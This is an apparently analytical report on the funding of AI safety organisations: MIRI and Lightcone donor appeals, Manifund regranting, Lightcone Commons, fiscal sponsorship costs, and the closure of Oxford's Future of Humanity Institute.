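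A donation also brings in matching money only if the drive would fall short of the maximum without it. MIRI's donors passed the $1.6 million maximum by $202,437, so any one donor who gave less than that could have given nothing, and MIRI would still have received the full match from SFF. Donors could not have known this in December, when it was doubtful that the drive would reach the maximum. Even the first count in January was only just above it, because mailed checks, employers' matching gifts and grants from donor-advised funds were still on their way. Lightcone's matching rate was much lower, but its known donations were more than $1 million below the maximum, so each dollar its donors gave brought in another 12.5 cents.

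Matching could still add new money by persuading people to give more. The rush of donations in the last week of MIRI's appeal fits this idea, but the tax deadline would produce a similar rush without a match. Lightcone's earlier appeal provides better evidence. After Emmett Shear, a technology executive, offered to match donations, one donor who had already given $3,000 gave another $30,000. The donor cited both Shear's offer and Lightcone having raised less than expected, so the match may not explain the whole second gift.

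### How small are the small donors?

The average gift in these two appeals was several thousand dollars, although fundraisers often call anyone who is not an institution or a multimillionaire a small donor.

| Appeal | From donors | Number of donors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, summer 2015 | $631,957 | 263 | $2,400 |
| Lightcone, for 2025 | just over $2M | about 600 | $3,300 |
| MIRI, December 2025 | $1,802,437 | about 350 | $5,150 |
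| Lightcone, for 2026 (Every.org page, August) | $1,458,355 | 69 | $21,100 |

The last row may exaggerate the difference. It includes only one donation channel, and the average is correct only if the page's total and its count of supporters cover the same gifts.

Averages also don't show how much came from the largest donors. About 50 of MIRI's donors gave roughly $5,000 or more. MIRI does not give their combined total, but if the other 300 donors averaged $1,000, those 50 gave about $1.5 million, or 83% of the money. Lightcone's appeal drew gifts ranging from a few hundred dollars to $100,000 from one couple. Its rewards are aimed at larger donors, with a T-shirt for gifts over $1,000, a plaque for those over $2,000, and a room or gazebo named after the donor for those over $20,000.

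One reader complained that the appeal's title, which mentioned bitcoin, made it seem that Lightcone did not want gifts of $20. Habryka explained that the title was a joke, but admitted that Lightcone relies on large private donations rather than many small ones. It would take 100,000 gifts of $20 to raise $2 million.

With so few large donors, one person's decision can matter a good deal. Two large gifts to Lightcone changed for reasons that had little to do with how well it had performed. Someone who had given $100,000 the year before, as much as 30 average donors, decided not to give again. This donor liked LessWrong but was unenthusiastic about most of Lightcone's other projects, and wondered whether its staff would do more good by doing their own research. The couple who gave $100,000 had roughly doubled their previous gift, mainly because less of their wealth was tied up in private companies.

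Donors outside the United States often cannot deduct gifts to an American charity. Lightcone first suggested that British donors use a service that turned out to charge a flat £2,000 on gifts below £102,000. That fee would take most of a $3,000 gift. Another service charged 4%, with a minimum of $250.

Some donors avoided the problem by swapping donations. An Australian who wanted to support Lightcone gave $1,500 to a global health charity that was tax-deductible in Australia. In return, someone who had meant to support global health gave the same amount to Lightcone. Swaps cost almost nothing, but each donor has to find a partner with the opposite problem.

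### Do small donors buy independence?

The argument for public appeals is that no single donor can dictate to an organization with hundreds of donors. This is mostly correct, even when gifts are as uneven as Lightcone's. A $100,000 donor supplies 5% of a $2 million appeal, so losing that donor would hurt Lightcone but would not close it.

Lightcone has used this freedom to do work that institutional funders that worry about their reputation might well have objected to. In 2025 it built the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report that urged the Democratic Party to moderate many of its positions. It has also rented Lighthaven to conferences whose speakers many people dislike.

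One reader suggested planning for a new AI safety forum that Coefficient would be willing to fund, in case Lightcone failed. Someone replied that it would be a mistake to build a forum around Moskovitz's political preferences. Independence from any one funder matters here because LessWrong's users criticize every major funder in the field, and they might do so less freely if one of them could close the site.

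But an organization can be independent in this way only if small donors can cover its budget. Lightcone needed about $2 million a year beyond its earnings, which is roughly what its appeals can raise. MIRI's $1.8 million was less than a quarter of its planned spending for 2026. Large reserves left MIRI free to take its present position on superintelligence, and two very large gifts now allow it to keep that position for several years. Because MIRI already has the money, those donors have less influence over it than they would if it needed a renewal every year, though it will probably still want them to give again someday.

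Lightcone has an advantage over most research groups in attracting small donors, because LessWrong's users know exactly what they have received. One commenter credited the site with making a career in AI safety possible and felt that giving less than $1,000 would be free riding. Another had tried to choose an amount that would fund the site if every user followed the same rule. Even so, only about 600 people gave to the appeal at the end of 2024, a year in which LessWrong had about 2.5 million visitors. A research group that publishes a few technical papers a year has a far smaller audience and should expect to raise much less from small donors.

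Habryka did not want Lightcone to get more than half its money from employees of the leading AI developers, and thought the right limit might be 40%. A commenter objected that 20 employees who disagree with one another are much safer than a single foundation, since they are unlikely to withdraw together. Habryka agreed that this would be better than relying entirely on Coefficient, but thought that people in one social group tend to change their minds together. Lightcone would then feel pressure not to offend them, even without any threats.

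He made an exception for safety staff at Google DeepMind, whom he considered more independent of their employer's financial interests. The limit is sensible, but it will be hard to keep if these employees become the largest group of new donors.

### Arguing about merit in public

Foundations usually ask difficult questions in private, but Lightcone had to answer them in the comments under its own appeal, where other potential donors could read the exchange. It also included a summary of one critic's case for not donating.

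Several people thought LessWrong could run on far less money, and one commenter suggested a tenth or even a hundredth of the cost. Lightcone's published budget for 2025 allotted $120,000 to hosting and software subscriptions and $1.4 million to the six core staff. Habryka replied that the staff keep the site alive. An earlier version of LessWrong had servers and moderators but little new development, and its users soon drifted away.

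New content more than tripled in 2025, and moderators had to reject large numbers of posts written by AI. This supports Habryka's case for a paid team, but it doesn't necessarily justify everything the team does. One overhaul of the site's code took about eight months of staff time, and Lightcone's staff disagreed about whether it was worthwhile.

Salaries had come up a year earlier, when an anonymous reader asked whether Lightcone had considered cutting them in half. Habryka answered that it had already done so for six to eight months. He had also given up his own pay entirely and donated about $300,000 to keep Lightcone running. Few employees of foundation-funded groups ever have to defend their salaries to strangers, but the reader thanked the team and said they would probably donate.

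**Bundling.** Donors cannot pay for LessWrong without also supporting Lighthaven and everything else Lightcone does. Habryka conceded this, but said that earmarking a gift would only free up other funds, because Lightcone already planned to spend more on LessWrong than donors were likely to earmark. Splitting the organization might please some donors, but they disagree about which half they would keep. One critic of LessWrong strongly endorsed Lighthaven, while other people valued LessWrong but did not want to subsidize a venue.

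**Lighthaven's customers.** The angriest dispute was about a conference at Lighthaven where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a speaker. A critic argued on the EA Forum that people had donated to support a place that would help humanity survive, and that some regretted it after learning that Lightcone was willing to rent to AI companies. Habryka said that Lighthaven mainly seeks out events it considers valuable and charges more for harmful ones, with "potentially enormous" premiums in the worst cases. He also thought that banning speakers he disagreed with would ruin Lighthaven as a place for debate.

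The critic then quoted Habryka's 2024 comment about charging AI companies a fair price and "maybe somewhat more as a tax". Habryka insisted that his policy had not changed and that the premium had always depended on the customer. For example, he would give DeepMind's safety team a discount, and charge an OpenAI team working on more powerful models much more than a safety team.

The two statements can be reconciled, but a donor who had read only the first would reasonably have expected a smaller premium. Habryka's case for letting conferences choose their own speakers is fairly strong. The critic's request that donors be able to see the rental policy before giving is also reasonable, and a short public statement of which customers pay extra would have met most of that request.

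The same critic accused Habryka of mishandling information from a private conversation. Habryka replied that he had not agreed to any conditions before hearing it. Two readers complained that the post was too vague for them to judge. A foundation could have asked Habryka and the critic for details in confidence, but donors reading a public thread had to decide without those details.

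## Manifund: crowdfunding and regranting

Most AI safety projects lack the audience that MIRI and Lightcone could appeal to, and many are too small or too new for a large funder to consider. Manifund, a San Francisco platform that Austin Chen founded in 2023, gives them two ways to raise money. Anyone can donate to a proposal on its website, much as on Kickstarter. The other is regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to a chosen individual, the regrantor, who decides which projects to fund.

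### Raising money from the crowd

An applicant posts a public proposal with minimum and target funding amounts. If donors offer less than the minimum, the project gets nothing. Donors and regrantors ask questions and give their reasons in comments under the proposal, where later donors can read them. Manifund's staff check that the grant is genuine, legal and compatible with Manifund's charitable mission, then credit the money to the applicant's account.

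The minimum matters most to a group that may be about to close, since few people want to be the only donor to an organization that shuts down a month later. In spring 2025, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws, had been turned down by its traditional donors and expected to close within 30 days without new money. It asked for at least $50,000 and at most $400,000 on Manifund. One reader of its appeal would not donate alone, but would have joined a pledge that paid out only if enough others joined. CAIP replied that Manifund's minimum worked in much the same way.

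CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby more freely than a charity but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. Charities can pass only limited sums to such groups, so Manifund was not sure it could handle the full $400,000.

CAIP also had to overcome adverse selection. If better-informed funders have all said no, a small donor may reasonably suspect a problem that nobody wants to mention in public. One reader raised this point, and CAIP had reported that a funder had heard unfavorable things about it from third parties. Another reader thought CAIP was probably the best use of extra money anywhere, and gave $10,000 after thinking about it overnight. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants that regrantors made between April 2025 and June 2026, none of them to CAIP.

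Apart Research, which helps newcomers publish AI safety research, did better when its funding was about to end in June 2025. It raised $135,000 on Manifund, but $115,000 came from four regrantors, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo, an independent researcher. Other donors gave the remaining $20,000.

Other large projects relied on regrantors even more. The eight projects that received the most from regrantors in this period raised $1.24 million on the site, 90% of it from regrantors. Most of the rest went to Lightcone, which already had a following. These projects were selected by how much regrantors gave them, so other donors may matter more elsewhere on the site. Still, a new group should not count on strangers finding its proposal.

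Three regrantors gave Lightcone $125,000 during its appeal for 2026. Even if this was on top of the donations through Every.org, the known total is only about $1.78 million.

### How regranting works

The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that depended on the FTX exchange's wealth, pioneered regranting and gave away about $100 million in six months. Manifund adopted the idea in 2023 with about $2 million and 14 regrantors, each with a budget of $50,000 to $400,000. The main donor nominated the regrantors with $400,000 budgets, and Manifund's staff chose those with $50,000 budgets.

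A grant usually starts with a conversation between a regrantor and a possible recipient. The regrantor writes a public explanation of the grant and Manifund checks it, but no committee has to approve it. The money can reach the recipient's bank in less than a week. The first regrantors were volunteers, and Manifund hopes each regrantor will spend at least five hours a month on the work.

Manifund (2025) looks for regrantors with good judgment, some spare time, and contacts that other funders lack. It prefers grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for new projects, because Coefficient should already know about any organization that has raised $1 million. It also asks large donors to add 5% for its own operating costs. Manifund had raised $2.25 million when it announced the 2025 program, and 5% of that would be about $112,000 for a staff of about two.

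By mid-2026, regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects. The average grant was about $15,400, but in the latest cycle eight projects received 56% of the $2 million that regrantors gave. The largest sum, $365,000, went to Forethought, which studies how society could manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. Regrantors also support established groups such as Lightcone, despite Manifund's preference for new ones.

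The platform as a whole handles more money than its regranting program. Manifund reported a total of $6 million in 2025 and $7.05 million, for about 167 projects, in the first ten months of 2026. AISTOF, the multi-donor fund for urgent gaps, gave $2.77 million (39%) of the 2026 total through its Manifund account. AISTOF also makes grants through other channels, so Manifund gives its grantees a convenient way to receive the money rather than a new donor.

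### Did one grant repay the whole program?

Manifund's best-known success is Timaeus, a group that studies how structures form inside AI models during training. Four regrantors gave Timaeus its first funding, $143,000, in August 2023. In June 2026 Timaeus announced it was merging into Resolution, the alignment research organization that received $160 million from Coefficient. According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), the early grant to Timaeus would by itself more than repay the entire regranting budget to date of $5.2 million.

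The calculation treats Timaeus as a startup and its donors as investors:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, mostly from SFF. Regrantors supplied 24% of it.
2. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, and calls this conservative.
3. $32 million is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023.
4. At that rate of return, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million.

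Manifund explicitly assumes that all donations in a year form one funding round and that Timaeus "sold" the same share of its impact every year. With a constant share, the value of the imaginary company grows in proportion to the size of its rounds, so the third step can compare the rounds.

But a startup that sells new shares every year dilutes its earlier investors, and the calculation leaves this out. If Timaeus sold a fraction *s* in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 investors would keep only (1 − *s*)³ of their original stake. With *s* at 20%, the $7.6 million falls to $3.9 million, which is less than the program cost. The grant repays the program only if Timaeus sold less than about 12% a year. Even without dilution, it repays the program only if Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit for Resolution's grant. Nobody can observe the dilution rate or the share of credit, so the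 claim could easily be true or false.

It is also unclear how meaningful the $7.6 million figure is. It measures money from a later funder, and a grant announced in mid-2026 cannot yet have produced much research. The method counts regrantors as right when Coefficient later agrees with them. A good project that Coefficient never liked would add nothing to the total, although supporting such projects is one of the main reasons to have other funders.

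The early grant may have changed less than the calculation implies, because SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 that same fall. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, said Manifund's money let the group start months earlier. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) claims only that regrantors were Timaeus's first funders, but not its bigger ones. Manifund also thinks the regrantors' public comments helped persuade SFF, in which case the $143,000 did more than let Timaeus start early.

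Finally, Manifund chose this example from 201 projects after seeing how they turned out. Looking at the successes makes sense in a program that expects a few of them to make up for many failures, and a single success could be big enough to do that. But the best result is also the one most likely to owe something to luck, so it is weak evidence of how next year's regrantors will do. Following every grant from 2023, including those that led nowhere, would be more informative. It might also make Manifund look better in one respect, since the $5.2 million includes recent grants that have had little time to succeed.

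Some smaller successes are better evidence of what regranting is good for. Manifund (2026) describes a $7,200 grant that paid for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness, when Long would otherwise have been applying for jobs. Few large funders would have considered such a small request. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. ChinaTalk, a publication that then had a budget of $35,000 a year, received $38,000 and now has five full-time staff.

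### New money or new decision-makers?

Regranting increases the number of people who can approve funding for a project, but not necessarily the number of donors. Two other programs work similarly and have much more money.

| Pool | Size | Where the money came from | Who picks the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regranting, 2023 | about $2M | One anonymous donor ($1.5M) and smaller grants from effective altruist funders | 14 regrantors |
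| Manifund regranting, 2025 | $2.25M at launch | Donors not named | 13 regrantors |
| SFF Speculation Grants | about $20M | SFF | About 40 speculators |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | about $45M | Tallinn, Moskovitz, two smaller funds and others | Funders, usually following some of 15 evaluators |

In 2023, about three quarters of Manifund's pool came from one anonymous donor. A project with grants from three regrantors might have appeared to have three supporters, but it could have lost all three if that donor had stopped giving. Manifund publishes the size of every grant and the reasons for it, but its 2025 announcement does not name the pool's donors. According to the announcement, they don't want to replace money that Coefficient would have given. This suggests that the pool is separate from Coefficient's, though grantees cannot check.

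The decision-makers also partly overlap. Manifund wants to invite grantmakers from Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic to become regrantors in 2026 (Manifund, 2026). It argues that professionals come across good projects that are too small or too strange for their employers. That is probably true, but a project that Coefficient's staff dislike would gain little if they judged it again.

Another change Manifund made in 2026 is more likely to bring in new money. It lets people with at least $50,000 to donate act as regrantors with their own funds. *Why self-fund your regranting* explains that Manifund will handle contracts and payments, and will receive the money for projects without charitable status. These donors can also lend or invest, and repayments go back to their regrantor accounts. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, has lent $400,000 to the group Ink & Switch through Manifund. Separately,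 the donor Anton Makiievskyi put $1 million into grantmaking.ai, a funding round that Manifund hosted.

SFF has its own version of regranting, called Speculation Grants. Its speculators each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve grants without waiting for SFF's main round. The combined budget was $4 million when the program started and is now about five times as large. A Speculation Grant also guarantees that the project can compete in a main round.

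The Survival and Flourishing Fund subtracts any Speculation Grants it has already paid from the amount a round later recommends. A project that has received $100,000 from a speculator and then wins a recommendation for $300,000 can expect another $200,000. The speculator mainly helps the project get money sooner, and provides some insurance in case the round recommends nothing.

### Regrantors' employers and friends

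Two regrantors who work at AI companies, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ethan Perez of Anthropic, gave about $560,000 in the latest cycle, or 28% of the total. More than half of that went to Forethought. Manifund has listed 34 people it hopes to recruit as regrantors for 2026, including seven employees of Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Not all 34 have agreed.

The money does not come from these regrantors' employers, and their jobs help them spot promising researchers. A group that campaigns against Anthropic may still doubt that an Anthropic employee will judge it fairly. It can approach a different regrantor, which is better than having to satisfy one program officer. But Manifund is now asking AI company employees to finance part of their own regranting budgets. If these employees come to provide most of the money as well as make most of the decisions, approaching another regrantor will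 help less.

Regrantors often fund people they know, and Manifund encourages this. For example, it would rather Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, fund his own students at the MATS research training program than fund MATS itself. In May 2026 Nanda gave $19,000 to a project that seems to have come from his group at MATS. A mentor knows far more about a student than a committee can learn from an application, but also has more reason to favor that student.

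People without such contacts are at a disadvantage. When the program began, commenters on the EA Forum complained that the first regrantors moved in similar circles. Rachel Weinberg, Manifund's engineer, agreed that the group was too centered on the San Francisco Bay Area and that applicants without connections there already found it harder to get funding.

Weinberg's $50,000 budget caused a sharper dispute, because she was married to Chen. One commenter thought this came close to corruption. Chen, who had given himself the same budget, answered that they both needed to make real grants to build a good website, and that the main donor had known in advance. Weinberg admitted it looked bad, but thought the money would otherwise have sat in a bank account. Another commenter argued that only the donor had standing to object. That seems too narrow, since applicants also have an interest in who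 chooses between them.

Regrantors' public explanations help somewhat with conflicts of interest. When Lauren Mangla gave Lightcone $50,000, she disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. This lets readers discount her endorsement, but they usually learn of such ties only after the regrantor has decided on the grant.

### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

For years, individuals and very small groups seeking AI safety grants usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It gave away $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, across 100 to 200 grants. Its managers closed it in August 2026, but its grantmaking had already fallen sharply in 2025, when it recorded only 20 grants, worth $1.2 million in total.

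The LTFF was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which bore the legal and reputational risk of its grants. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of the managers wrote that many of the most exciting grants, such as those to individuals, companies or groups close to politics, were also the riskiest for CEA. Over time the manager had begun to rule out grants that CEA would find hard to process. The managers also had other work they considered more valuable, and other funders had started making many small grants.

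They retired the name as well, because they did not want new people to inherit a reputation that rested on the old team's judgment. EA Funds, the part of CEA that ran the LTFF, started a Transformative AI Fund under a new manager. The new fund received about $0.9 million of the LTFF's remaining $3.7 million and is trying to raise much more. The old managers kept control of the other $2.8 million and planned to give most of it away through Lightcone Commons.

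### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka of Lightcone launched this platform in July 2026. Applicants fill in one form that many funders can read. Evaluators, including Habryka, rank the projects they would support, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how closely. Funders can also choose projects directly.

When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) gives the example of one funder who would pay up to $100,000 for a project and another who would pay up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The split is meant to stop funders from holding back in the hope that somebody else will pay. A project that can't wait for the next round can approach a "direct grantor", who pays at once and gets the money back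 if the round later supports the project.

At launch, Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. By November the estimate had risen to about $45 million, and Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* announced that the grants had been decided. Manifold Markets, the prediction market company where Chen worked before Manifund, reported receiving $275,000.

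Funders pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with 2% going to evaluators and 3% to Lightcone. The platform waived the whole fee for the LTFF, whose managers include Habryka, and charges less to funders who give large amounts. On $45 million, Lightcone's 3% would be at most about $1.3 million. That is almost as much as the $1.4 million Lightcone needed from donors to survive 2026, though Lightcone must also pay to run the platform. One of the first funders was Moskovitz, whose foundation had stopped supporting Lightcone. The platform may therefore give Lightcone some income from donors who would not fund LessWrong.

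Lightcone Commons gives its grantees less new money than its list of funders suggests. In the tentative list published at launch, Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for about $15 million of the $24 million. Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on others contributing $10 million. Because both men also finance SFF, a group with grants from SFF and Lightcone Commons may depend on the same two people for both.

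A project that seeks funding through Manifund gains a second set of judges, and no funder or evaluator can veto a grant that someone else wants to make. But several funders may follow the same evaluator, and evaluators can usually read one another's assessments. One bad review could then cost a project money from several funders who would once have judged it separately.

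## Universities and fiscal sponsors: FHI, BERI and others

Manifund receives money for projects that have no charitable status. Other charities do this for whole teams, often for years, in an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. The sponsor's 501(c)(3) status lets the project accept money from donors who give only to charities. A research group inside a university uses the university's status in much the same way. Either arrangement can bring in new donors, but all of the group's money passes through one institution the group does not control.

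### Two models of sponsorship

Most American sponsors use Model A, Model C or both. *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (Petkeviciute, Sattely and Squire, 2023) surveyed 100 sponsors and found that 72% offered Model A and 68% offered Model C.

Under Model A, the project becomes part of the sponsor. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* explains that the sponsor employs the project's staff, owns its assets and owes its debts. If the project can't pay a supplier, the supplier will ordinarily sue the sponsor. The sponsor's board can overrule the project's leaders because it is legally responsible for what they do. Under the terms in Superbloom's *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026), the sponsor also owns the intellectual property a project creates unless the two agree otherwise in writing, so a research group would want such an agreement before it wrote much code.

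Under Model C, the project stays separate from the sponsor, employing its own staff and handling its own legal and financial affairs. The sponsor accepts donations for the project and passes them on as grants, but must still make sure the money goes to charitable purposes. Some sponsors do this by reimbursing expenses instead of paying in advance, which is awkward for a group with no savings.

Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) gives typical fees of 10% to 15% for Model A and 4% to 9% for Model C. AI safety projects can get Model A for less. Ashgro, which specializes in AI safety, charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, depending on the project's size and complexity, according to its *FAQs*. Each project's leader becomes an Ashgro employee.

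Convergence Analysis is a research nonprofit that also hosts outside teams. Its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* lists a fee of about 7% of spending for programs that spend at least $100,000 a year. Convergence holds the grants, runs payroll, keeps the books and files the tax returns, while the team does the research and raises the money. Applicants get an answer within two weeks of a first call.

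Another sponsor, SparkWell, takes projects from many causes, including AI Safety Brazil. According to *Announcing SparkWell*, it charges 7% of the funds a project raises and expects the project to become independent within 6, 12 or 24 months. Educopia, which works mainly with library and publishing groups, lists fees of 15% for Model A and 10% for Model C in *Fiscal Sponsorship*.

A low fee may not cover the sponsor's costs. SparkWell also had a grant from EA Funds, and 48% of the sponsors in the survey that spent under $10 million a year said they did not recover the full cost of their services.

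### The donors that sponsorship opens up

The main gain is access to donor-advised funds, most of which give only to established charities, and to private foundations that want recipients to be public charities. A Model A project also has no public support test of its own, because the sponsor files one tax return for everything it hosts. A $2 million foundation grant that would dominate a small charity's public support calculation may hardly matter to a sponsor with $50 million of varied income, but it could matter a lot to a small sponsor that hosts several projects with the same main funder.

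Having a fiscal sponsor does not make a project eligible for every grant. Under its *Fiscal Sponsorship* policy, the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government funder, bars groups that are ineligible on their own from applying through a sponsor. For *Considering Barriers to Funding Fiscal Sponsorship*, Zettas, Ely and Andersson (2026) interviewed 68 leaders of sponsors and sponsored projects. According to these leaders, funders often see sponsored projects as less legitimate and resist paying the sponsor's costs when these appear as a fee. The funders themselves might describe their reasons differently.

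The sponsor's legal limits also apply to the project. Ashgro's projects cannot support candidates for office and can do only limited lobbying, so sponsorship by a charity would not suit a group whose main work is getting an AI bill through Congress.

### Lightcone's years under CFAR

A sponsored project can become large. Lightcone and its predecessor team spent about seven years under the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. In that time Oliver Habryka's team rebuilt LessWrong, opened Lighthaven and itself sponsored some younger projects.

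Habryka then set up a separate 501(c)(3) and sought $1 million for it on Manifund, where he raised $82,005. He expected many of the staff to move to the new charity, and others to stay with CFAR at first and work for Lightcone under contract.

The proposal's budget gives a rough idea of what independence costs. Lightcone planned to spend $4.3 million in a year before subtracting Lighthaven's income, including $400,000 on overhead, legal and miscellaneous costs. A 7% fee on the same spending would have been about $300,000. Lightcone would have had to spend some of the $400,000 either way, so independence may not have been more expensive. The choice is easier for a project that spends $100,000 a year, because a 7% fee would be $7,000, which would not buy much bookkeeping, payroll and legal advice.

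### What a university adds and what it charges

A university can apply to research councils, academic foundations and other funders that favor or require an academic host. It also gives the groups it hosts access to doctoral students, a respected name and freedom from the public support test. In return, it applies its own rules on hiring, pay and spending, and takes a share of most grants as overhead to pay for buildings, libraries and administration.

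American universities negotiate an overhead rate with the federal government, often 50% to 60% at large research universities. The rate is a percentage of the research's direct costs, so at a rate of 55%, overhead takes up about 35% of the whole grant. Foundations often cap overhead, commonly at 10% to 15%. The table shows what would happen to a $1 million grant.

| Arrangement | Charge | Left for the research |
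|---|---|---|
| Sponsor, 5% of revenue | $50,000 | $950,000 |
| Sponsor, 7% of spending | $65,000 | $935,000 |
| Sponsor, 10% of revenue | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| University, overhead capped at 10% of direct costs | $91,000 | $909,000 |
| University, overhead capped at 15% of direct costs | $130,000 | $870,000 |
| University, negotiated rate of 55% | $355,000 | $645,000 |

The last row somewhat overstates the overhead, since negotiated rates usually exempt some costs, such as expensive equipment. The sponsors also look cheaper than they are, because a sponsored group normally has to rent an office with the money left after the fee, while a university group's overhead usually covers its space.

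With a cap, a university costs about the same as a sponsor and provides more. But the university may lose money, because the capped payment might not cover the cost of hosting the group. A small department that loses money this way has little reason to want more such grants.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford had plenty of money in its last years but could not spend it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. FHI studied threats to humanity's survival and produced much of the early academic work on the dangers of advanced AI.

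FHI's income was fairly diverse at first. Sandberg (2024), who had worked there since 2006, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that up to 2016, 60% of its income came from the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin had endowed, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin, and 20% from private donors. Being part of Oxford also helped FHI get public money. The EU paid for an early project on human enhancement, and the European Research Council later awarded €2 million for work on decisions under uncertainty.

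The drawback of this variety was that FHI sometimes did less relevant research in its early years to pay its bills. Sandberg describes the work for Amlin, on flaws in the insurance industry's risk models, as useful but not a natural fit.

Open Philanthropy removed that pressure with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. FHI grew to about 40 staff, but it still depended on the faculty to hire people and process grants. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. FHI also found it almost impossible to hire senior researchers from outside philosophy.

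In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. Because of the freeze and the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires, FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that a philanthropic funder also offered to pay for FHI's COVID-19 forecasting project to expand. The university found it too difficult to accept the money, partly because the project needed outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

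The faculty sometimes negotiated exceptions to the hiring freeze, but by June 2022 FHI's headcount was back to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and Oxford closed FHI on April 16, 2024.

Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for research, and that it decided on the closure after doing so. According to Bostrom, the reason was that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. In 2023 Oxford had suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996. It concluded that August that he did not hold racist views, and Bostrom says it told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure.

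Nearly all the detailed testimony comes from FHI's side, but some of it is critical of FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former staff member, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff traveled without risk assessments, and the faculty once had to keep paying for a guest's SIM card because FHI had forgotten to cancel it. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which was poorly received. Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional group under the same faculty, outlasted FHI, so a better relationship might have helped FHI last longer.

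Leaving Oxford might have saved FHI, but more donors would not have, because a freeze on fundraising and hiring makes any donor's money hard to use. Senior staff discussed becoming independent, joining one of the university's colleges or moving to the Faculty of Physics, but they valued the Oxford name and none of the plans worked out. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when FHI still had most of its researchers and a major funder.

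### BERI: a charity that spends money for universities

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) helps university groups avoid this kind of delay. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded it in February 2017. A research group tells BERI what it needs, and BERI buys it or hires someone to do it, at no charge to the group. The researchers keep their university posts, and the money BERI spends for them does not have to go through the university's accounts.

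The founding proposal, BERI (2017), gives two early examples of BERI's help to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI arranged its first workshop at short notice and outside office hours, when no university staff were free to help, so BERI hired an event coordinator. A student had been maintaining CHAI's website alongside research. BERI's web developer took over and usually made changes the same day.

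BERI could also try out several contractors on small jobs, typically for two months, before offering anyone a larger one. BERI's director, writing as sawyer (2022), later gave a better example of its speed in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*: hiring a research assistant for a month on two days' notice.

The proposal was for $403,890 over 18 months, with $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI and $162,490, or about 40%, for BERI's own operations. That share is high compared with a sponsor's fee, but the core staff were also setting up a new organization and looking for other groups to help. By July 2023, BERI had provided more than $6 million of support to groups at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere.

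BERI made money easier to use but did little to diversify where it came from. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists about $17 million that BERI had received by July 2022. Jaan Tallinn gave more than $7 million directly and over $1.6 million through SFF, and Open Philanthropy gave over $3.3 million, so two funders supplied about 70% of the total. BERI's later income was also mostly donations. Cause IQ shows that contributions made up $6.9 million of its $7.3 million revenue in 2023.

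FHI was interested in working with BERI from the start. BERI could hire a contractor or buy equipment for researchers at Oxford, but it could not renew their university contracts, which is what FHI eventually needed.

### Why GovAI left Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should manage AI, began inside FHI and became its largest team. It left in 2021, three years before FHI closed. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's bureaucracy.

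GovAI gave a different explanation at the time. Its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind. The university told GovAI that Dafoe could not hold both posts, and that its status as an Oxford research center depended on his appointment. GovAI had already been considering independence, partly for the "much lower administrative overhead", and most of its members worked at other institutions anyway. The two accounts are compatible, since Dafoe's job offer explains the timing of GovAI's departure and the bureaucracy helps explain why it didn't look for another director and stay.

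After GovAI left Oxford, CEA temporarily hosted it as a fiscal sponsor while it set itself up. GovAI relaunched with plans for a conference, student prizes and possibly grantmaking, which it credited to its greater flexibility. Leaving the university also gave it more control over its money. Its named funders were Open Philanthropy, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and EA Funds, which all had close ties to effective altruism, so the move had not, at that point, widened its range of donors.

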